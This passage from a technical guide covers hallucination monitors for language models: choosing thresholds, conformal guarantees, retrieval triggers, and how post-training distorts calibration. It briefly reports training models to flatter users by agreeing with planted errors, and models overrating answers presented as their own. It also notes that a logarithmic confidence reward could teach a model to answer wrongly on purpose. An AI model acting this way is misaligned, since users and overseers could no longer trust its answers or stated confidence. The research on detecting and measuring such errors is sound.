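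Both formulas need a calibrated probability. A builder with only a raw score can instead calculate the total loss at each candidate threshold on the labelled answers and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested 50 combinations of test setting and uncertainty signal. When they chose thresholds by trying them out on labelled data, calibrating the score never changed a decision.

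The last rule sets the threshold by how many answers staff can review. If they can review 500 of every 10,000, the threshold is the score that only 5% of answers exceed. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) gives this rule for limiting how often a system searches for documents. The rule needs no labels, but it gives no estimate of how many errors the monitor will catch.

### How the share of fabrications changes the result

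Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5%) are fabricated and the rest are right. A monitor that catches 60% of fabricated answers at a 10% false-alarm rate will flag 300 fabricated answers and 950 right ones, so only 24% of its 1,250 flags are correct. The other 200 fabrications are among the 8,750 answers it didn't flag.

| Share fabricated | Answers flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are fabricated |
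|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,050 | 60 (6%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| 5% | 1,250 | 300 (24%) | 200 (2.3%) |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 800 (10%) |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but most of its flags are false alarms when fabrications are rare, and unflagged answers are much more likely to be fabricated when fabrications are common. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 86% of this monitor's flags would be correct, far more than users would see. Builders should therefore estimate the share of fabrications from a random sample of real traffic.

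The share of flags that are correct can vary a lot between models. With the same catch and false-alarm rates, 60% of the flags on AA-Omniscience would be correct for Claude Opus 5.5, which gets about one answer in five wrong, but only 32% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which gets about one in fourteen wrong.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that meets a target on a few hundred labelled answers may miss it on the next few hundred. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, correct for this by making the threshold slightly stricter when the labelled sample, called the calibration set, is small. Different methods limit different rates, and a useless system could satisfy each of these limits:

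| Method | What it limits | How a useless system could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention | the share of all questions that get a wrong answer | decline every question |
| Conformal factuality | the share of edited answers that still contain a false claim | delete every claim |
| Multiple testing | the share of right answers that the monitor flags | flag nothing |

All three assume that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, new questions have to come from the same mix as the calibration set, and the model, instructions and documents have to stay the same. The guarantee covers the average over all questions, not each type separately. If four-fifths of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, a system can meet a 5% limit while failing on 1% of the easy ones and 21% of the hard ones.

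### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have the system answer only when a confidence score reaches a threshold. To limit wrong answers to a share α of all questions, the builder takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration questions and k is how many of them the system would answer wrongly at that threshold. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the system also answers the next question wrongly. With 999 questions and a 5% limit, k can be at most 49. With fewer than 19, even k = 0 exceeds the limit, so the system has to decline every question. This happened in the researchers' tests with 10 and 15 questions.

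The limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Anyone who reads it as the error rate of the answers they receive will trust the system too much. In a trivia test with a 10% limit, a system using log-probability answered 6.2% of all questions wrongly and declined 54%, so about 14% of the answers it gave were wrong.

The researchers tested a Gemini Pro model with three confidence scores. The first was the log-probability of the answer. The second, the match count, was how many of ten further samples the model judged similar to the answer. The third, the expected match count, was the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The table shows the share of questions each system declined, using the largest calibration sets.

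| Questions | Limit on wrong answers | Log-probability | Match count | Expected match count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling puzzles, some with long answers | 5% | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Scheduling puzzles, some with long answers | 10% | 22% | 11% | 12% |
| Trivia | 10% | 54% | 100% | 65% |

The system abstained on 100% of the questions because of confident errors. On more than a tenth of the trivia questions, the model apparently gave a wrong answer that all ten samples matched. No threshold on the number of matching samples could filter out these errors, so the system could only keep its guarantee of staying under 10% by answering nothing, which made it useless.

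The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too loose. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested stricter versions whose guarantee holds with 95% probability for the builder's own set. With large sets, the best of these declined about as many questions as the basic rule.

### Removing doubtful claims

Declining a whole biography because of one doubtful date wastes the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims and keep the others:

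1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and people mark each claim true or false.
2. A score estimates how well supported each claim is. In the best version, GPT-4 counts how many of five further samples contain the claim.
3. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold at which every claim it keeps is true, and at which this stays so for any stricter threshold.
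4. The software sorts these thresholds and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 50 answers and a target of 80%, that is the 41st.
5. For new answers, it deletes every claim below this threshold and a language model joins the rest into readable text.

If the questions are exchangeable, the probability that an edited answer contains no false claims is at least 1 − α. This standard is strict because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the people marking the claims were right and that the final rewriting adds no new claims.

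On GPT-4's biographies, the method raised the share of entirely correct answers from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it cut his date of birth and award nominations but kept his career. Each test used only 50 questions, and when Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split them into calibration and test halves, the result had a standard deviation of about 9 points. A builder who calibrates on 25 answers for a target of 80% could easily get 70%.

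Deleting claims is riskier in a chain of reasoning, where a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims also be coherent.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the main assumption fails. They calibrated on 50 labelled items from GPT-4 and applied the threshold to answers from smaller open models. Correctness could then fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. Correctness fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration set brought correctness back to the target, but left many more answers with no claims. An empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee, so builders should report how many answers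 are empty alongside correctness.

### A limit on false alarms

The multiple-testing detector of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combines several uncertainty scores. Its calibration set contains only questions that the model answers correctly. For each score, the detector calculates how unusual the new value would be for such a question:

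p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

If only 9 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 1%. Flagging a question whenever any of its four p-values fell below 10% would cause far too many false alarms, because each score adds another chance to flag a question wrongly. Instead, the detector sorts the p-values and sets stricter limits for the lower ones. With four scores and a 10% false-alarm target, it flags the question if the lowest p-value is at most 1.2%, the second lowest at most 2.4%, the third lowest at most 3.6% or the highest at most 4.8%. These limits leave out a small safety margin.

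With a large enough calibration set, the method guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays below the target with a probability the builder chooses. This guarantee does not cover how many fabrications the detector catches. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration questions were too few for a strong guarantee, and they adjusted the limits to give a 10% false-alarm rate in the test. Their results therefore show how well the combination works but do not test the guarantee.

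At that rate, the detector caught 57% to 71% of the questions labelled as hallucinated on CoQA and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy caught 51% to 57% on CoQA and 76% to 87% on TriviaQA. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and counted the question as correct only if at least 18 had enough words in common with the reference answer. A question that the model got right 17 times out of 20 thus counted as hallucinated. This labelling favours all such scores, because they measure variation between samples. Catch rates on single answers from a deployed system are likely to be lower.

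### Declining, warning and reviewing

In the example above, if 5% of answers are fabricated, declining every flagged answer withholds 950 correct answers to stop 300 fabrications. This may be reasonable for questions about drug doses but not for film trivia. Showing flagged answers with a warning keeps the correct ones available, but about three in four warnings would be wrong, and users may learn to ignore them. Marking only the doubtful claim gives users something specific to check.

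Human review avoids both problems, but reviewing 1,250 flagged answers at two minutes each takes about 42 hours. Reviewers also need access to sources.

A second model can check some answers instead, if the system has documents to compare them with. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model with 184 million parameters scored claims against a reference text about as well as gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose language model. They say the small model needs more than 100 times less computation. Their estimates give a saving of only about 30 times if gpt-oss-20b is called once per claim, but about 150 times if five calls are averaged, as in their earlier experiments.

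The system can also try again. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, does this by default. It first transcribes each stretch of audio at a temperature of 0. If the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%, the software retries at higher temperatures, in steps of 0.2 up to 1. It also retries if the text compresses unusually well, which is a sign of a repeating loop. If the average is low and the model also assigns a high probability to nobody speaking, the software skips the passage.

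### Searching for documents

A flag can also trigger a search, so that the model answers again using the documents found. The best-known early system is FLARE, introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The model drafts its next sentence, and the system keeps it if every token's probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system searches for documents and the model rewrites the sentence using them. If the draft contains an error, using it as the search query can bring up the wrong documents. For example, if the model wrongly writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the search may return pages about that university. FLARE therefore either removes the low-probability words from the query or searches with a question that those words would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

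FLARE decides whether to search based on the probability of the least likely token, so a harmless choice of wording can trigger a search. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) describes a later system, DRAGIN, that also considers how much attention each token receives and ignores very common words. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) instead uses the mean negative log-probability of the complete answer. Raising its threshold lets more questions skip the search, but the model answers those questions less accurately.

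*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that simple uncertainty scores needed fewer than one search and at most about two model calls per question. They beat more complicated methods on simple questions and roughly matched them on questions that combine several facts. Dong and colleagues used a harder comparison, testing two Qwen3 models against policies that ignore the question, such as always reading one passage or reading one for a random half of the questions, with the same limit on the average number of passages.

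When the limit was half a passage per question, searching only for the doubtful answers raised accuracy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of one passage or more, the benefit depended on how often documents do harm. If a perfect trigger chose between no search and a fixed number of passages, its advantage over the better of "always search" and "never search" would be

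maximum gain = min(share of answers that documents correct, share that documents spoil)

On TriviaQA, giving Qwen3-8B five passages from a small collection that usually contained the answer corrected 33.7% of its answers and made 3.7% wrong, so always searching was nearly optimal. With passages from a general Wikipedia index, the figures were 14.7% and 13.2%. On that index, the trigger skipped the search for 61% of questions and gained 5.1 points at a limit of two passages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was right 68.2% of the time without documents and 61.6% with five Wikipedia passages. Before building a trigger, builders can use a few hundred labelled questions to measure how often searching corrects an answer and how often it makes one wrong.

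The trigger also takes time, because the model has to answer once before the system can score the answer. In the Wikipedia test, that first answer took Qwen3-8B 107 milliseconds, while searching and answering with one passage took 132. The trigger therefore saves time only if it skips the search for more than 107/132, or 81%, of questions. Across all settings, this break-even point ranged from 73% to 96%. At equal delay, the trigger was still ahead of the other policies in only three of the seven settings.

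The new answer can still be wrong after a successful search. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard uncertainty scores may not rise when the retrieved documents contradict the answer.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can use the same signal to decide when it needs help. *ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that search the web. It compares the mean token entropy of each step with a lower and an upper threshold. The agent continues alone below the lower threshold and always gets help above the upper one. In between, the probability of getting help rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another model provides the help by looking up similar past mistakes and writing a hint.

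To set the thresholds, the researchers labelled steps as right or wrong and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of error from entropy. The threshold is the entropy at which that probability reaches 50%. They repeated this on many random redraws of the data and used the range that contained 95% of the results, which shows how uncertain the threshold is. Any builder can do the same.

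Entropy separated right from wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.72, but only 0.62 for earlier steps, where a good agent may be exploring several options. A weak signal can still be good enough when a false alarm only adds an unnecessary hint. With hints triggered by entropy, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four sets of web tasks rose from 32.2% to 41.5%, while the best method that supplied similar experience at the start of the task reached 34.8%.

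### Running cheap checks first

The checks differ greatly in cost. Token scores are almost free, and *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a probe trained to predict semantic entropy adds less than a millisecond per token. It puts sampling and grouping at 5 to 10 times the cost of token entropy. A builder can therefore run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on the answers it flags:

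average cost = cost of cheap check + (share flagged × cost of expensive check)

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 500 of them fabricated, a first check that takes little compute might catch 80% of the fabrications and flag 30% of the right answers. It would then send 400 fabrications and 2,850 right answers to the second check, which takes more compute. If the second check catches 75% of those fabrications and flags 10% of those right answers, the system ends up with 585 flags, of which 300 are correct. It catches as many fabrications as before with fewer than half the flags, and the second check runs on only about a third of the answers.

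These numbers overstate the benefit of the second check if both checks measure the same model's uncertainty. The second check will often flag the same correct answers as the first, so it removes fewer false alarms. Wrong answers with low uncertainty scores pass the first check and never reach the second. Comparing the answer with a document is a better second stage than another uncertainty score, and for high-risk topics the builder can send every answer to that stage, whatever its first score.

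Staging also makes delays uneven, since most users get an answer at once and a few wait much longer. A score for the whole answer is available only when the model has finished, so a system that shows text as the model writes it has to hold the text back, check it sentence by sentence as FLARE does, or correct it after the user has read it.

### When to set the threshold again

A new model needs a new threshold. In *ExpSeek*, the thresholds for intermediate steps were 0.31 and 0.41 for Qwen3-8B but 0.88 and 1.38 for Qwen3-32B, so a step with an entropy of 0.6 would always trigger help for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Part of the difference may come from the share of wrong steps in the data, because a model that makes fewer mistakes reaches a 50% chance of error only at a higher entropy. The same model also needs a new threshold after an update, because post-training can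 shift the scores, and after a change to the instructions, the temperature or the document collection.

Traffic can change on its own, and the share of answers that the monitor flags is a useful warning because measuring it requires no labels. In the main example, the monitor flags 12.5% of answers when 5% are fabricated and 20% when 20% are fabricated. But a rise from 12.5% to 20% could also mean that fabrications have stayed at 5% while the false-alarm rate has risen from 10% to 18%, perhaps because users have started asking more open-ended questions. Lowering the threshold is the right response only if fabrications have increased.

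Distinguishing the two requires new labels, including labels for answers that the monitor didn't flag. Labelling only the flagged answers reveals false alarms but no misses. Finding the misses takes a fair amount of work, since 500 unflagged answers would contain only about 11 fabrications if the rate were 2.3%. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats declining to answer as something to learn continuously from feedback, which would suit traffic that keeps changing. For a planned change of model, the builder can run the new version on saved questions, label a sample of its answers and set the threshold before any user sees them.

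## How post-training distorts the probabilities

A base model's probabilities are often a good guide to how frequently it is right. Post-training usually makes them less reliable, because the resulting assistant gives its answers much higher probabilities without being right much more often. A monitor can still work after that change if the answers keep the same ranking by probability, but not if wrong answers get the same probabilities as right ones.

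### Calibration before and after

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and they took the model's probability for that letter as its confidence in the option. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model picked that option too rarely.

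The same researchers looked briefly at an assistant trained from these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for giving answers people prefer. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three tests. If an assistant gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, that temperature changes the 97% to 68% and each 1% to 11%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

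OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reported that RLHF harms calibration. Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results since then. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

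The clearest recent comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It tested each base model, the instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned version in the chat format, which marks each part of the text as coming from the user or the assistant. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in each case.

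| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, but only by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points respectively. The worst ECE, 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B, is about what that model would get if it assigned 100% probability to every answer, since its accuracy in that format was 58%. In each family, the larger model was better calibrated after training than the smaller one.

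Fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracy figures match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, but the increases for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models are too large for chance to explain.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Some monitors, such as P(True), show the model an answer and ask whether it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the result depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then measured the model's confidence with P(True), by asking for a percentage, and by asking for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They tested all four options of each question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers placed in the assistant's turn.

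The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than the user's, which the researchers call ownership bias. The average difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. Each question had four options and only one could be right, so the confidences should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's part of the conversation, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, had the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. A tendency to flatter the user would have made the models more confident in the user's answers instead.

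To correct this, the monitor presents the answer as the user's before asking about it, which takes no extra computation. With P(True), this lowered the ECE by 0.098 on average. Some of that gain would have come from anything that lowered an overconfident model's scores across the board, because three of the four options were wrong. The paper's main results don't include AUROC, so a builder should check whether the change also improves ranking. It may, because in one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the assistant.

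These results also weaken the older advice to ask a model for its confidence instead of reading its probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. In the newer study, the stated percentages of the six instruction-tuned models in the chat format had ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for the probabilities of the answer letters. The comparison is not quite fair, since the letters' probabilities have to add up to 100% and the stated percentages don't, but a builder still shouldn't assume that asking is better.

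### Why predicting text produces calibration

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why it should be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation that covers whole answers, however they are worded. They group sampled answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the largest group's answer is right 70% of the time on questions where that group has 70% of the samples.

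Pretraining minimizes prediction loss, which is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the training text. Suppose that on some set of questions the model gives 70% of its probability to one answer that is right only 60% of the time, and the other 30% to an answer that is right in the remaining cases. The choice between the two answers contributes this much to the average loss:

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

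If the model split its probability 60–40 instead, the figure would be 0.673. It could do this by scaling every wording of the first answer down by one factor and every wording of the second up by another, which would leave the part of the loss that comes from wording unchanged. An overconfident model can therefore always lower its loss by becoming less confident, and an underconfident model can do so by becoming more confident.

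The full argument has three steps, and the evidence for them varies:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
2. Pretraining has already made every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, supported by a proof of a weaker claim.
3. The adjustment is easy if the model can estimate how its own answers will be distributed. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall it has to change its probabilities from the first token, before it has settled on any wording. The researchers prove that a small extra circuit could do this if it had running estimates of where the answer is heading. They don't prove that training would find the circuit.

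The third step only requires the model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would output Paris and how often Rome, so the model doesn't need to have learned the right answer.

The theory also applies only when the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, where correct answers differ from common human beliefs. The good result on TruthfulQA in 2022 came from prompts that listed the correct answer among the options.

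### Why rewards and reasoning break it

Reinforcement learning doesn't minimize prediction loss. Take the same two answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and suppose that the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest when q, the model's probability for the first answer, is 1. Reward training therefore pushes q towards 1, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. Prediction loss, by contrast, is lowest at q = 0.6. The theory doesn't rule out good calibration after reward training, but it gives no reason to expect it.

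Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so according to the theory it should distort the model's probabilities less than other kinds of post-training.

Step-by-step reasoning undermines the third step of the argument, even in a base model. Before working through a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer, so it can't adjust its first tokens to make that answer more or less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning is useful for the same reason, since it leads to answers the model couldn't have given immediately.

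### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. The models answered in a single word or phrase, in a sentence, or with step-by-step reasoning.

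Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Their calibration was about the same whether they gave a word or a sentence, and models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

To find out which stage of training worsens calibration, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This result fits the theory, but it comes from one small model family. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who attributed poor calibration to instruction tuning itself and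 to synthetic training data, so the question is still open.

Less predictably, reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer to questions like this is right nearly every time.

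A monitor with a threshold set on trivia questions will raise false alarms here if the system shows the user the most common of many answers. If the system instead shows a single sampled answer, the score is accurate, because that answer has only a 60% chance of being right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on the harder set, which was mostly competition-level problems.

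To test the mechanism, the researchers also trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this well, and calibration was poor where it predicted badly, as with reasoning. The test needs no correct answers, so a builder with an open model could use it to get a warning of poor calibration before labelling anything.

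### When miscalibration does no harm

Suppose a base model assigns confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to three answers, and post-training changes these to 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99. The order stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But a monitor that flags answers below 0.8 would go from flagging two of them to flagging none. Moving the threshold to 0.97 restores the original flags, though the monitor now needs finer measurements because the three scores lie within 0.09 of each other. Log-probabilities are precise enough for this, but counting sampled answers is not, since ten samples will usually all agree at either 0.96 or 0.99.

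*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets with two prompts, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. But the more accurate models' scores were better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC across the 14 models.

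| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |

Plaut and colleagues then let the models decline questions when their confidence was low. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong one lost one or two. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a confidence threshold that improved the scores substantially, even though the probabilities were badly calibrated.

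Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that ranking is less useful for deployment than calibration because the scores themselves have no clear meaning. That matters little for a monitor whose builder chose the threshold by testing it on labelled examples.

### Does the ranking suffer too?

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. They tested no base models, so we can't tell from their results how much is lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR have almost the same accuracy in the table, but their AUROCs are 0.757 and 0.599. Something other than knowledge must explain the gap, and differences in post-training are one possibility.

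Training that rewards flattery did not significantly worsen calibration in one experiment, although it might be expected to because it rewards a model for agreeing with false statements. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in its prompts. Agreement earned one point and contradiction lost one, with up to half a point extra for confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103 (p = 0.38), and accuracy barely changed.

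The word "collapse" in the title is therefore misleading. The starting model also seems to have been instruction-tuned already, because it corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before the flattery training. So the experiment measures what a short course of flattery training adds to an existing assistant, which is very little. The paper doesn't report AUROC, but nothing in it suggests that ranking got worse.

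Training for reasoning is more worrying. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software gives each final answer one point if it is right and zero otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on two kinds of task and then scored its answers by the average probability of their tokens.

| Trained and tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
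|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs) | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, adding its accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 99% on both HotpotQA and mathematics. Confidence was this high because the model had usually settled on its answer while reasoning. The tiny differences that remained still ranked the answers fairly well on HotpotQA but were nearly useless on mathematics. A builder has to test the probabilities on labelled answers to tell these two situations apart.

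*Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the tokens of a model's reasoning. The study tracked token entropy while training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, looking only at the 5% to 10% of tokens where the model was unsure and training had noticeably changed its probabilities. Entropy at these tokens began at about 1.6 for all attempts, then fell faster and further in wrong attempts than in right ones. After that, a monitor that flagged high entropy at these tokens would have been more likely to flag right answers than wrong ones.

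This curve shows averages from training, so a score for the whole answer wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also compared the log-probability of each final answer with and without the preceding reasoning. The reasoning usually made the answer more probable when every attempt at a problem was right, and tended to make little difference when every attempt was wrong. With an open model, a monitor could compute this difference in one extra pass over the answer, though the researchers used it as part of a training reward and not to detect errors.

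None of this work reports the AUROC of one score on one set of questions before and after each stage of post-training. Until someone publishes that, the safest reading is that ranking usually survives ordinary chat training on short factual questions and may not survive heavy reward training on mathematics.

### Rescaling the probabilities

The easiest fix is to correct the probabilities after training. A single temperature works if post-training has sharpened all the model's distributions by about the same factor. If it has sharpened some more than others, a single temperature will leave some answers overconfident and make others underconfident. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a component that predicts a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, this method improved calibration after RLHF by 10%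 to 50% compared with earlier methods.

When the options are fixed, a builder can correct the probabilities further. Sahoo used matrix scaling, which computes a new score for each option from the log-probabilities of all four. He fitted it on 200 labelled questions and measured the ECE on another 800. The ECE fell by 40% to 64%, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 points because the correction can change which option ranks first. The flattery-trained model ended up with an ECE of 0.042, lower than the 0.060 of the model it started from. Matrix scaling has no direct equivalent for free text, where the possible answers aren't known in advance.

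Applying a temperature to the whole distribution can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, although passing the final score through an increasing function cannot. Suppose one question has two possible answers at 60% and 40%, while another has a top answer at 65% and three others that share the rest equally. At a temperature of 2.5, the first question's top answer falls to 54% and the second's falls to 40%, which reverses their order. Whether this helps depends on the model, so a builder who changes the temperature should recompute the AUROC.

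### Paying for accurate confidence

A developer who controls the training can change the reward instead. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q after its answer, and use this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster scores best on average by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 points on average if the model states 30%, but loses 0.4 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

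Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, the same guess would lose 0.31 points on average even with the best possible confidence. An answer that is certain to be wrong would lose nothing if given with zero confidence, so training could teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They compared it with ordinary reward training on HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs the model needed, leaving many questions without a reliable answer. The figures are for each model's stated confidence.

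| | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward stated nearly the same confidence every time, so its confidence could not be used to rank correct answers above wrong ones. RLCR corrected most of this problem and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It helped less on unfamiliar questions, where the ECE was still high at 0.21.

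RLCR repairs the model's stated confidence, not its token probabilities. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69, and using them requires no new training. On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. RLCR's responses were also longer, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92, because the model discussed its uncertainty before stating a number. Leaving out that discussion shortened responses to 113 tokens and raised the ECE to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's 0.37.

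A stated confidence is also easy to use with commercial models that withhold log-probabilities. But only the developer can train the model to state it, and rewarding the model's own confidence without checking it against correct answers is risky.

### Reading confidence from the base model

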